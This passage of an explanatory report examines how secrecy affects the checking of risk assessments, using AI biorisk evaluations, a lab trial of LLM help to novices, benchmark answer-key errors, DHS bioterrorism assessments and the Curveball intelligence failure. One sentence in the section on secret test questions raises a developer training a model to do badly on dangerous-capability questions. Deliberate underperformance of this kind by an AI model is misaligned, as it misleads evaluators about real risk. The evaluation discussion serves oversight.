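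*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an academic critique, called for more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm. It recommended experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warned governments against requiring tests without a sound method.

Ho and Berg considered two common objections from sceptics. The first is that people can learn some laboratory skills only through hands-on practice, and a multiple-choice test can't measure those skills. The second is that an attacker would need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some force but neither was decisive. Virologists did not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and plenty of people already have access to laboratories.

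Anthropic had conceded part of this in the Claude Opus 4 card, saying it was unsure how uplift in a test translated into uplift in the real world. It had also funded longer studies of laboratory skills. SecureBio, which writes several of the tests in question, answered the critics in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The post agreed that studies of people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence, but argued that question tests still had an important place in a hierarchy of evidence that starts with purely theoretical arguments. That is reasonable as long as developers treat a high score as a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't help much with deciding how large the danger is.

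### A laboratory trial with a published design

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of study the critics had asked for. The researchers randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 people could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters off.

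The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks with harmless materials that together represented part of the work of producing a virus. They had safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

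A trial's primary endpoint is its main outcome, which researchers name in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. Here it was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this is not evidence that AI made people worse. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

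The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, while experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. So few participants succeeded that the trial could detect only a very large effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

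Other outcomes were more favourable to AI. On a task involving keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others partly undoes the benefit of assigning people to groups at random. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

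To make better use of these partial results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For example, if 20% of people with only the internet succeeded at a task, the estimate for people with AI would be about 28%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

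The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one was uninformative, so its estimate of 1.42 is less reliable than a primary endpoint result would have been. Several alternative models did give similar overall estimates. The upper limit of 2.62 can't be compared with the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had used as its lower level of concern, because Anthropic's participants wrote plans, while this study's participants worked at a lab bench.

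Outsiders can check much of this. Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began and the statistical plan before they knew who was in which group, and they published their analysis code. They also disclosed their changes, such as cutting the amount of material required for success in one task to a fifth of the original figure after the trial ended but before they knew the groups. An advisory board with specialists in biosecurity and virology approved publication after considering the risks, so at least in this case a detailed method did not have to stay secret.

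The trial was not fully independent of the AI industry. One of its funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It had a representative on the advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design. The critics are also a small group who contribute to one another's work. Righetti was a senior author of the trial and had commented on a draft of Ho and Berg's article. Jasper Götting, who led the work on the Virology Capabilities Test, commented on the same draft and helped to adjudicate the trial.

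The models available to the AI group included o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. But it made little visible difference to most novices in a real laboratory. The participants' transcripts suggest some reasons. Models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and novices had trouble recognising the errors. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

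These results can't be carried over to the models of late 2026. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the trial included no later generation. Models have since improved on question tests, but the trial showed that such scores are a poor guide to practical help, so they can't be used to update the 1.42 figure. Newer models might make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people are getting more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues warned against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

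The researchers also did not test everything an attacker would have to do. They supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. The trial did not measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Righetti could not judge a score of 69% because he did not know how many of Gryphon's questions had correct answers. Two benchmarks that are not about weapons suggest how many mistakes can remain in a test written by experts.

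*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 very difficult questions on more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the project and released the questions publicly, apart from a private set. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Because the questions in Humanity's Last Exam were public, FutureHouse could use human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

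The organisers replied with their own figures. Phan and colleagues had several experts review 300 questions sampled from all subjects and let the question writers respond. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if they counted a question as faulty whenever a single reviewer objected, a method they considered close to FutureHouse's.

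The organisers had a fair point about single reviewers. In several cases, one expert knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. Some questions drew on contributors' own unpublished experiments, so a reviewer could not have found the answer in a journal. Others asked for the most plausible option on a list, not one beyond dispute. Still, an answer that specialists can't confirm is a weak basis for marking a model wrong, even if the answer is true. The organisers also rewarded people for reporting errors and promised to keep updating a version of the test.

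The selection method probably made the problem worse. A question went to review only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, only 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also remain, so they make up about 21% of the test instead of 5%.

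Epoch AI found even more errors in FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, of which outsiders can read only twelve. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. A month later it released a corrected version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems (147 of the original 350), correcting 135 and removing 12.

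The corrections raised models' scores but left their order much the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts on a news-collecting site. If that is right, the flawed version could rank models adequately but understated what they could do. The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment had a similar weakness, since its ranking could stay the same despite a mistake that roughly doubled some of the absolute risks. In a biological test, an understated score is the dangerous kind of error, because a developer may compare it with a fixed threshold and wrongly conclude that the model falls below it. Comparing models with human experts who answered the same flawed questions reduces the problem, since the experts lose marks too.

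Open access allowed a rival group to find errors in Humanity's Last Exam, publish a number that embarrassed the organisers and offer a replacement. The organisers then had to explain how they counted. FrontierMath is mostly private, and its owner found the errors and disclosed them voluntarily. Private tests can therefore be corrected, but outsiders have to rely on the owner to look for mistakes and report them honestly, and they can't examine the corrections. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and is one of the companies with an interest in the scores, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

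Neither case gives an error rate for secret biological tests. FrontierMath contains no biology, and Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions related to weapons of mass destruction. Developers of a biological test may have chosen and reviewed their questions differently. Both benchmarks also attract attention because their error rates were high, and a test that passed an audit would have made less news. Even for the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which anyone can read, reviewers estimated error rates of 18%, 25% or 29%, depending on how they checked the answers and what they counted as an error.

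## How does secrecy affect the finding and fixing of errors?

FutureHouse could check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the organisers had published them. Most people who might check a secret assessment never get to see it. Secrecy also affects what happens after someone finds a mistake, and it can hide weaknesses that the assessors themselves know about.

Most obviously, secrecy means that fewer people read the work. Only 13 committee members reviewed the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment for the National Research Council, and according to DHS, the peer reviewers of the committee's report could not read the assessment. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz concluded that classifying technical information "may easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". The Moynihan Commission, a panel that Congress created in 1994 to study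 government secrecy, quoted this passage in its 1997 report.

The organisation under review also helps choose who reviews its work. DHS asked the National Research Council for its review, and OpenAI decides which outside testers may use an unreleased model. Invited reviewers can still be harsh, as the Council was with DHS. But an organisation can avoid its known critics, and testers who want access to the next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one. The Moynihan Commission warned that some officials welcome "insulation from outside scrutiny" and stretch secrecy beyond what the law allows.

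Secrecy usually prevents replication too, and repeating a calculation catches mistakes that reading about it does not. For example, a reader can find a wrong formula in a written description, but has to run the program to tell whether it uses the formula described.

When two sides disagree about secret material, nobody else can judge between them. The public had to take DHS's word about which formula for repeated attacks its program had used. Secrecy can hurt the organisation as well as its critics. If the classified appendices did answer some of the committee's complaints, DHS could not prove it in public.

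People who use a secret assessment may not see how weak its evidence is. An official who receives only a ranking, or a verdict that an AI model is below a threshold, can't allow for doubts the authors left out.

### A simple model

The chance of finding an error depends on how many people look and on how much they can see. Let p be the chance that any one reader spots a particular error in material open to them, k the number of independent readers, and s the chance that the error lies in the visible part. One reader misses a visible error with probability 1 − p, and all k readers miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

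chance of finding the error = s × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

The table uses an invented value of 0.1 for p.

| Readers | Everything visible (s = 1) | Part hidden (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% |
| 13 | 75% | 45% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 59.7% |

When s is 0.6, readers who see only the visible part have at most a 60% chance of finding the error, however many of them there are. Nine readers who see everything have a 61% chance, so on these assumptions a small panel with full access does slightly better than an unlimited public with partial access. If an organisation uses both, with 13 cleared reviewers seeing everything and 50 other people seeing the visible part, the chance is about 90%.

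The advantage of a small panel disappears when errors are hard to spot. If each reader has a 1% chance of spotting an error, 13 readers with full access have a 12% chance of finding it, while a thousand readers of a fully public document are almost certain to. Some errors are easy to spot only for someone who happens to know an obscure fact, and an organisation picking 13 reviewers can't know in advance who that person is.

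An agency could release 95% of a document and still hide most of its errors if they were concentrated in the other 5%, so s is not the share of pages the public can read.

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that readers are independent. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If every reader has a 20% chance of spotting half of all errors and no chance of spotting the other half, because they all share a blind spot, the average p is still 0.1. But five readers find an error 34% of the time instead of 41%, and fifty readers find it 50% of the time instead of over 99%. A shared blind spot limits the share of errors that readers can find, as hidden pages do, and showing the same people more material doesn't raise that limit.

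The formula also leaves out what happens after a reader reports an error. The owner has to accept that the error is real and correct it. Extra readers raise false alarms as well as finding real errors, and secrecy makes the false alarms harder to dismiss.

### Matching access to errors

Reviewers need different material for different kinds of mistake.

| Kind of error | What a reviewer needs | Example |
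|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The formulas, and ideally the program | The formula for repeated attacks |
| Bad inputs | The data and their origin | Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key |
| Wrong scope | The stated purpose | Questions meant for professional biologists, used to judge whether a model could help novices |
| Wrong conclusion | All three | A verdict of "below the threshold" that the test results don't support |

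Publishing an assessment's purpose is rarely dangerous, nor is publishing most formulas for combining probabilities or scoring a test. The data are more often hazardous, since they can include a biological agent's properties or a model's answers to dangerous questions. An organisation could therefore let the public check its scope and formulas, and show the data only to a few cleared reviewers. The public still couldn't fully check the conclusion, which is usually what people care about most.

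Seeing the data may not be enough, because a reviewer also has to know where they came from. A hundred consistent reports are less convincing if one man supplied them all.

### Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. They found no sign of the mobile factories the agencies had described.

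President Bush appointed a commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. Its staff could read every document that the agencies had used in judging Iraq's weapons programmes. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, traces the agencies' judgement about biological weapons mainly to one informant, code-named Curveball.

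Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who falsely told German intelligence officers that he had worked on mobile factories for biological agents. The Germans passed summaries of his interviews to a US military intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. He claimed to have been at a factory in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers, but travel records later proved that he had been outside Iraq at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began.

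Secrecy helped this error survive. The Germans refused to let American officers question Curveball, saying that he would not talk to Americans and spoke no English. But an American who met him briefly in May 2000 for a medical evaluation found his English excellent. The Silberman-Robb Commission accepted that the lack of access made his story harder to test, but noted that the CIA routinely checks informants it can't meet. The military service that distributed his reports didn't try to check him. Its staff regarded themselves as a "conduit" and thought judging his credibility was the analysts' job.

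The Estimate also hid how much it depended on Curveball. It attributed the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", although he had supplied about 100 reports and the others only one each. One of the others was a known fabricator. The military service had issued a warning about him in May 2002 but had not attached it to his report, and analysts began using his claims again in July. To avoid this, they had to remember the warning and recognise him as the source, but reports did not always make sources easy to identify. Poor record-keeping and the protection of sources both contributed to the mistake.

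Even inside the CIA, people who doubted Curveball did not know how much depended on him. In the autumn of 2002, a German representative told the head of a CIA division over lunch that he feared Curveball was a fabricator. The division head passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

Allied governments made the problem worse by exchanging intelligence without revealing its source. Several services could then rely on the same informant and appear to confirm one another independently, although in the model they counted as only one reader.

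The analysts' assumptions did more damage. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, and afterwards they expected Iraq to be hiding things. CIA weapons analysts knew by early 2001 that Curveball's handlers considered him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service warned the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite pictures from 2001 showed a wall across the route he said the mobile factories had taken, but analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone watching by satellite.

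Once analysts reasoned like this, hardly anything could count against their theory. CIA staff wrote in a memo to a senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches" by United Nations inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The error also spread to assessments of chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Silberman-Robb Commission that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons made them more confident again.

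The CIA's weapons analysts saw the messages about Curveball's behaviour and analysts at other agencies did not, but both groups believed him. Sharing the messages more widely would probably not have changed the analysts' minds, because those who saw them explained them away. The commission similarly blamed the error "first and foremost" on "strong prevailing assumptions" about Iraq.

Sharing the doubts about Curveball could have helped the people who used the Estimate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days removing doubtful claims from the speech he was to give to the United Nations in February 2003. The Silberman-Robb Commission found no evidence that anyone told him about the doubts, and Curveball's claims stayed in the speech. Powell had the necessary clearance, so no secrecy rule prevented the CIA from telling him. The commission called this lapse a failure of management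 and leadership.

An episode involving nuclear weapons suggests that readers with different assumptions can help find errors. In October 2002 the US embassy in Rome received documents that described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. State Department analysts soon suspected a forgery, but the CIA did not examine the papers for months. When the United States gave copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, the inspectors immediately saw that the documents were fake. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, a mistake anyone could have caught by checking a calendar.

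Two of the CIA's most senior officials said they could not remember the warnings that subordinates described giving them, and the commission could not establish exactly who had told whom. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the commission had interviewed neither Curveball nor the Germans who handled him. German officials told the newspaper they had made clear that they could not verify his story.

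Publication also let an outsider find a question that the commission had not answered. In *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, Aftergood (2006) describes how Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, noticed a brief reference to American contractors who had carried out a "replication" of Curveball's factory design and found that it worked. CIA staff had listed this result among the reasons for believing Curveball. But a workable design shows only that someone could build such a factory, and an outside reader could have made that objection in 2002 if the CIA had shown them the list.

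We can't tell from the Iraq case how often secret assessments go wrong, because commissions investigate disasters and correct classified judgements attract little attention. Openness would not have guaranteed a better answer, since only a few Iraqis knew the truth and other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons.

### Why keep an assessment secret?

The main argument for secrecy in biology is that openness can help attackers as well as reviewers. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) observed that people commonly assume knowledge and its spread are good, and easily overlook the harm knowledge can do because that harm is often subtler than a physical threat. Publication is also hard to undo, whereas an agency that keeps a document secret can still release it later.

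Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied the argument to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). They wrote that security experts increasingly have to worry more about biological information than about biological materials, and that existing controls are poorly suited to information. They advised scientists to anticipate hazards before starting an experiment, estimate how much a finding would help well-meaning and malicious people, and then disclose the finding in the way that most disadvantages malicious people.

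The case of botulinum toxin H shows how a withheld finding can be wrong. In 2013, Californian scientists announced what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They kept its genetic sequence secret because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. About two years later, other government scientists reported that an existing antitoxin did neutralise it. Withholding the sequence was reasonable given what the discoverers believed, but it meant that fewer people could check whether they were right.

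Critics of the information-hazard argument point out that whoever judges what is hazardous can't know how inventive an attacker will be. That person may also want secrecy for other reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment. If an organisation doesn't explain its rules for withholding material, outsiders can't tell whether it is being cautious or hiding something. The argument also can't justify withholding details that wouldn't help an attacker, which was Ho and Berg's complaint.

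In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish suggest that for some ideas, telling a single key researcher can achieve almost all the benefit of publication and avoid most of the risk. That makes sense for a warning if the researcher knows how to fix the problem. It works less well for checking an assessment, because a single reader with a 10% chance of finding any given error will, on average, miss nine errors out of ten.

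Test-makers keep their questions secret because models may memorise leaked ones. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a 100-question test. If 30 questions and their answers have leaked and the model has memorised them, it will score about 30 + 0.5 × 70, or 65%. The inflated score might lead a developer to add safeguards it didn't need, and the test would no longer show whether models were improving. A developer that had the questions could also train its model to do badly on them, which would be more dangerous than an inflated score.

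Confidentiality can also make people more candid. The German representative who warned the CIA about Curveball said that his service would deny it in public to avoid embarrassment. He might have said nothing if he had expected his remarks to become public. In December 2002 a CIA officer and an analyst argued heatedly about Curveball in a closed meeting, and the officer said plainly that the agency should not rely on him. But secrecy did not protect officials from their own superiors, and according to the Silberman-Robb Commission, the criticism became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the hierarchy.

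Informants need stronger protection, because exposure can endanger them or their families. CIA officers feared that Iraq would kill Curveball's relatives if it identified him. They could have kept his identity secret and still told policymakers that the judgement depended on one man whom the CIA had never questioned.

Closed groups can also correct their own mistakes. CIA analysts exposed Curveball, though no journalist or outside scientist had forced them to investigate. In the summer of 2003 they went to Iraq, questioned the people he had named as colleagues, and found that none of the supposed designers knew him. In September they interviewed his former supervisors, and by the end of October they had reported that his story was "all false". Epoch AI likewise found the errors in its own mostly private mathematics benchmark.

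The CIA's correction was slow and came too late. The analysts began their work after the invasion was over, and the agency did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004, about seven months after the analysts had reached their conclusion. Managers worried about how withdrawing the reports would look to the agency's leaders and the rest of the government. The CIA's inspector general gave more defensible reasons, including that the agency wanted to let investigators in Iraq finish and to question Curveball directly, which the Germans finally allowed in March 2004. In October 2003, a second informant withdrew his claims about mobile factories, but nobody had recalled or corrected his report by the time of the commission's report.

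The analysts also succeeded because they had new evidence from site visits and witness interviews, which had been impossible before the war. An agency that assesses a rare event, such as a large biological attack, may wait decades for such evidence. Until then, it depends more on readers who can find faults in its reasoning.

### The Moynihan Commission and its critics

According to Government Executive's *Panel* (1997), the Moynihan Commission concluded that a government does not have to choose between openness and security, because "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall." When officials classify too much, people who handle the documents become careless and leaks become routine. Guards and reviewers also have to spread their attention over material that doesn't need protection.

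The president and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose the 12 members of the commission on government secrecy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, chaired it, and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman, was his deputy. The commission estimated that the government and its contractors, excluding the CIA, spent more than $5.6 billion on protecting classified information in 1995. It could not put a figure on less tangible harms, so its work doesn't show how many errors went uncorrected because of secrecy.

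Their main proposal was a law on classification, which presidents had until then mostly regulated by executive order. According to a summary by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, information would lose its classification after 10 years unless an agency certified that it still needed protection. After 30 years, the agency would have to show that release would cause demonstrable harm. A national centre would oversee declassification and report to Congress.

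Some reviewers were enthusiastic, including Weinstein, who in *The Cult of Secrecy* thought the recommendations the most sensible in years. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), a report for Congress, listed opponents' main objections to the resulting bill: that its standard for classifying information was vague, that it would give Congress a stronger role, and that it would create uncertainty for managers. Intelligence and defence officials had already resisted a milder reform, which President Clinton approved in 1995 only after months of delay.

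The objection about vagueness is serious for biological assessments. To apply a rule that weighs the harm of release against the public's interest, officials would have to judge information whose danger they can only guess at. The commission's general claim doesn't settle such cases either, because a government might protect its secrets better by having fewer of them and still be right to keep a particular table of agents classified.

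Congress never passed the bill. About 20 years later, a witness who had also testified to the commission told Congress that most of the commission's recommendations had "never happened", according to testimony published by Unredacted. One partial exception is the National Declassification Center, which President Obama created by executive order in 2009.

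## What partial disclosure have governments and biologists tried?

After the edition the committee reviewed, DHS produced three more full editions of the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, in 2008, 2010 and 2017. Officials told auditors they had acted on nearly all of the committee's advice. The public can't read these editions, and neither of the outside bodies that later examined DHS's work published a check of the mathematics.

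### Who could read the later editions

Congress asked for a broader review of risk analysis at DHS, and the National Research Council appointed a second panel. Its report, *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), covered six of the department's models and methods, including the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. DHS told the panel that it was following most of the 2008 recommendations. The panel considered this response "incremental" and still had "serious doubts" about whether the assessment was useful or reliable.

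The panel objected mainly to the model's complexity. The model needed more expert estimates than the few specialists in the subject could support, and only its developers at Battelle could run it. The panel also did not know how anyone could validate it. The panel judged DHS's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes much more favourably, partly because modellers can compare their predictions with real disasters.

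The panel found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had declined to rely on the 2006 or 2008 edition. HHS develops and buys drugs and vaccines against biological attacks, so it was one of the assessment's main customers. One important reason it gave was that DHS had sent it a document without the software or the underlying data, so its staff could not change an assumption and see how the results changed. They wanted, for example, to group all the outcomes in which patients would need help with breathing, because the same preparations would work against several agents. One staff member said that HHS could make "much better decisions" with DHS's database and intermediate results. A DHS representative pointed out that other customers, including the Department of Defense and the White House, were satisfied, but the panel did not think this answered the complaint.

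HHS was already reading the classified results, so the need to keep secrets from the public can't explain why it received so little. Computing power was not an obvious obstacle either, since the final calculation for the 2006 edition needed little of it. The National Research Council blamed the poor transparency of DHS's models mostly on complexity and weak documentation, and in some cases also on security restrictions. Because of those restrictions, DHS could not fully explain to the Council's panel how the department turned gaps in its knowledge into requests for new intelligence, and the panel recommended that cleared outside experts review that process.

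By 2011 other departments had more influence on the assessments. GAO found that DHS had asked HHS to comment on the 2006 edition only after writing a draft. DHS had since set up a working group for each of its terrorism risk assessments, with specialists from HHS, the Department of Defense and other agencies. The groups met every one to three months, and members could examine results, request special studies and comment on drafts. A separate group of intelligence specialists reviewed the data on threats. But DHS had no written procedures for this consultation and relied on personal relationships between officials. It had drafted a charter for one group and then abandoned it.

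GAO's auditors had obtained the classified assessments, access that outside critics lack. But Congress had asked them how DHS and HHS worked together. They read the assessments to find out how the departments had developed them, and did not test the formulas.

### What DHS said it changed

DHS had scheduled the next full edition for 2014 but released it in May 2017. Officials interviewed for GAO's *Biodefense* (2017) said managers had told staff to deal with the earlier criticism first. The committee's report therefore influenced the assessment, but more than eight years passed before DHS released a full edition that it presented as its answer.

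Officials said they had acted on 12 of the committee's 13 recommendations. They rejected the advice to replace the experts' probability ranges with single numbers, which DHS had already opposed with good arguments in 2008. GAO described several of the changes but said it had not independently assessed whether they met the recommendations. The table compares the main criticisms with what an outsider can confirm.

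| Criticism of the 2006 edition | DHS's response | What the public record confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices | Models of adversaries' decisions in the 2017 edition | That DHS reported using such models, but not how they work |
| Risk shown only as shares of the total | Among the 12 recommendations officials said they had acted on | That DHS could supply absolute estimates by 2011 |
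| Incomplete documentation | Reports on the models and methods, on a secure website | That DHS reported doing this; only approved users can read them |
| No economic or agricultural losses | An economic model, and a start on agriculture | That the work on agriculture was unfinished in 2017 |
| Wrong formula for repeated attacks | Direct estimates by intelligence analysts from 2008 | Only DHS's own statement |
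| Ranges instead of single probabilities | Rejected | That DHS kept the ranges |

The entry on agriculture suggests that "acted on" can mean very little. In 2008 DHS said it was already adding agricultural losses to that year's edition, but nine years later GAO described officials as "beginning to incorporate" them. In the intervening years, DHS completed a separate assessment of attacks on farming, which covered five animal diseases and two plant diseases. Critics faulted its modelling and narrow choice of scenarios, and DHS then planned new models for the next edition. The early work may not have been good enough to keep, but a reader who had seen only the 2008 statement would have thought the problem was solved.

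The change to the model of terrorists' behaviour matters more, because it concerns the committee's most important objection. GAO says the new models assume an intelligent adversary who picks the strategy that best serves its aims. In one passage, officials say they used these models for terrorists' decisions about transport and targets. Elsewhere GAO also mentions the choice of agent, but says experts supply information on how likely various attacks are. These passages don't make clear whether the model now calculates the choice of agent or still takes it from experts. The answer could affect the whole ranking, because experts' opinions about that choice strongly influenced the 2006 results.

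The new edition also covered more, with 37 agents instead of 28 and more than 5 billion scenarios, of which about 600,000 had predicted effects. The program calculated the consequences of each scenario 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty. Scenarios share their probabilities, so experts didn't have to make billions of judgements. Ten independent yes-or-no steps, for instance, produce 1,024 paths from only ten estimates. Still, the 2010 panel had asked for a much simpler model, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that DHS built one. The survey behind the 2017 edition had 15 respondents, all selected by DHS, and officials wanted more people to take part.

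The assessment's results now show whether an expert's figure came from official reporting or was the expert's own opinion, which should help anyone allowed to read them. Readers of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq had no comparable way to see how much of it depended on one informant.

The most specific corrections were to laboratory data. DHS runs a secure laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and it used the 2010 edition to decide what its scientists should study. Staff looked for highly uncertain inputs that had a large effect on the estimated consequences, and they listed 22 priority gaps. For many agents, analysts had been relying on measurements of substitute or unrelated organisms. Officials said the new experiments led them to update 62 data points for eight agents. This process corrected errors without an outside critic, but GAO did not report how much any value changed or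 whether any agent moved in the ranking.

### An indirect check on normalization

The public can learn something about absolute risk from another document, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015). This unclassified working draft describes a government project that compares terrorist attacks with other national emergencies. For biological attacks, the project used estimates of likelihood, deaths, illnesses and economic losses from a combined 2011 DHS assessment, which incorporated the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment. The project defined risk as frequency multiplied by impact.

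That calculation would have been impossible with only shares of an unknown total, so DHS must have been able to supply absolute figures by 2011, as the committee had wanted. It is unclear from the draft whether the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment itself included these figures, and they remain secret.

The project published its estimates of environmental damage and of how many people an attack would force from their homes. It classified the frequencies of attacks and also every comparison of risk based on them. The definition of risk makes this necessary if the frequencies are to stay secret. Suppose the government published an impact of 1,000 displaced people per attack and a risk of five displaced people per year. A reader could divide five by 1,000 and find that officials expected one attack every 200 years. (These numbers are invented.)

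The draft describes the method only in enough detail for a cleared reviewer to reproduce the estimates with DHS's software. For everyone else, it lists a few unclassified publications. One is an article by Barry Ezell and colleagues; Ezell had helped defend DHS's approach in 2008. Another is the committee's report, which the draft, seven years after the dispute, describes as "somewhat dated" but still the most comprehensive and critical review.

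### The assessment's uncertain future

By 2024 DHS was promoting a newer product, the CBRN Strategic Risk Assessment Summary. Mary Ellen Callahan, then head of DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, called it a "capstone document" in her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (Callahan, 2024). She said the summary combined information on threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and helped federal, state and local officials find gaps in their defences and set priorities. Her written testimony contains no results, formulas or account of outside review. It also doesn't mention the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment by name, so a reader can't tell whether the summary draws on an edition later than 2017.

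The 2018 law that established the office had not made it permanent, and Callahan told the subcommittee that uncertainty about its future was driving people away. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it lost about a tenth of its federal employees, 24 people with more than 300 years of combined experience. The House had passed a bill to keep the office open, but the administration's 2026 budget request proposed dissolving it and moving its work to other parts of DHS.

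This would not necessarily end the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, because a different part of the department, the Science and Technology Directorate, produced the 2017 edition and was already planning a sixth version at the time. It is unclear whether DHS finished that version or was still updating the assessment in 2026.

### The spent nuclear fuel study

The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, had fought before over a secret report about nuclear power plants. The dispute ended with a public version that contained all the main findings.

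Used reactor fuel stays hot and highly radioactive for years, and plant operators keep it under water in deep pools. In 2003 a group of independent analysts argued that terrorists might drain a pool, and that the metal casing around the fuel could then catch fire and spread radioactive material over a large area. They wanted operators to move older fuel into dry casks, heavy containers cooled by air. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, rejected their analysis as too pessimistic. Congress asked the Academies for an independent opinion.

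The regulator and DHS paid for the study, but the Academies chose the panel. Its members received classified briefings on the regulator's finished and unfinished studies of possible attacks. They also visited power plants and considered scenarios that they or other experts had proposed. This made them more independent than a reviewer who sees only a finished document, because they could ask about attacks that the regulator had not chosen to study.

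The panel's classified report, delivered in July 2004, concluded that, under some conditions, an attack that drained a pool could start a spreading fire and release a large amount of radioactive material. The panel did not endorse everything the independent analysts wanted. Dry casks could not replace the pools entirely, because freshly used fuel has to cool in a pool first. The panel recommended more analysis of individual plants and, in the meantime, suggested installing water sprays and rearranging the fuel so that the hottest pieces were not next to each other.

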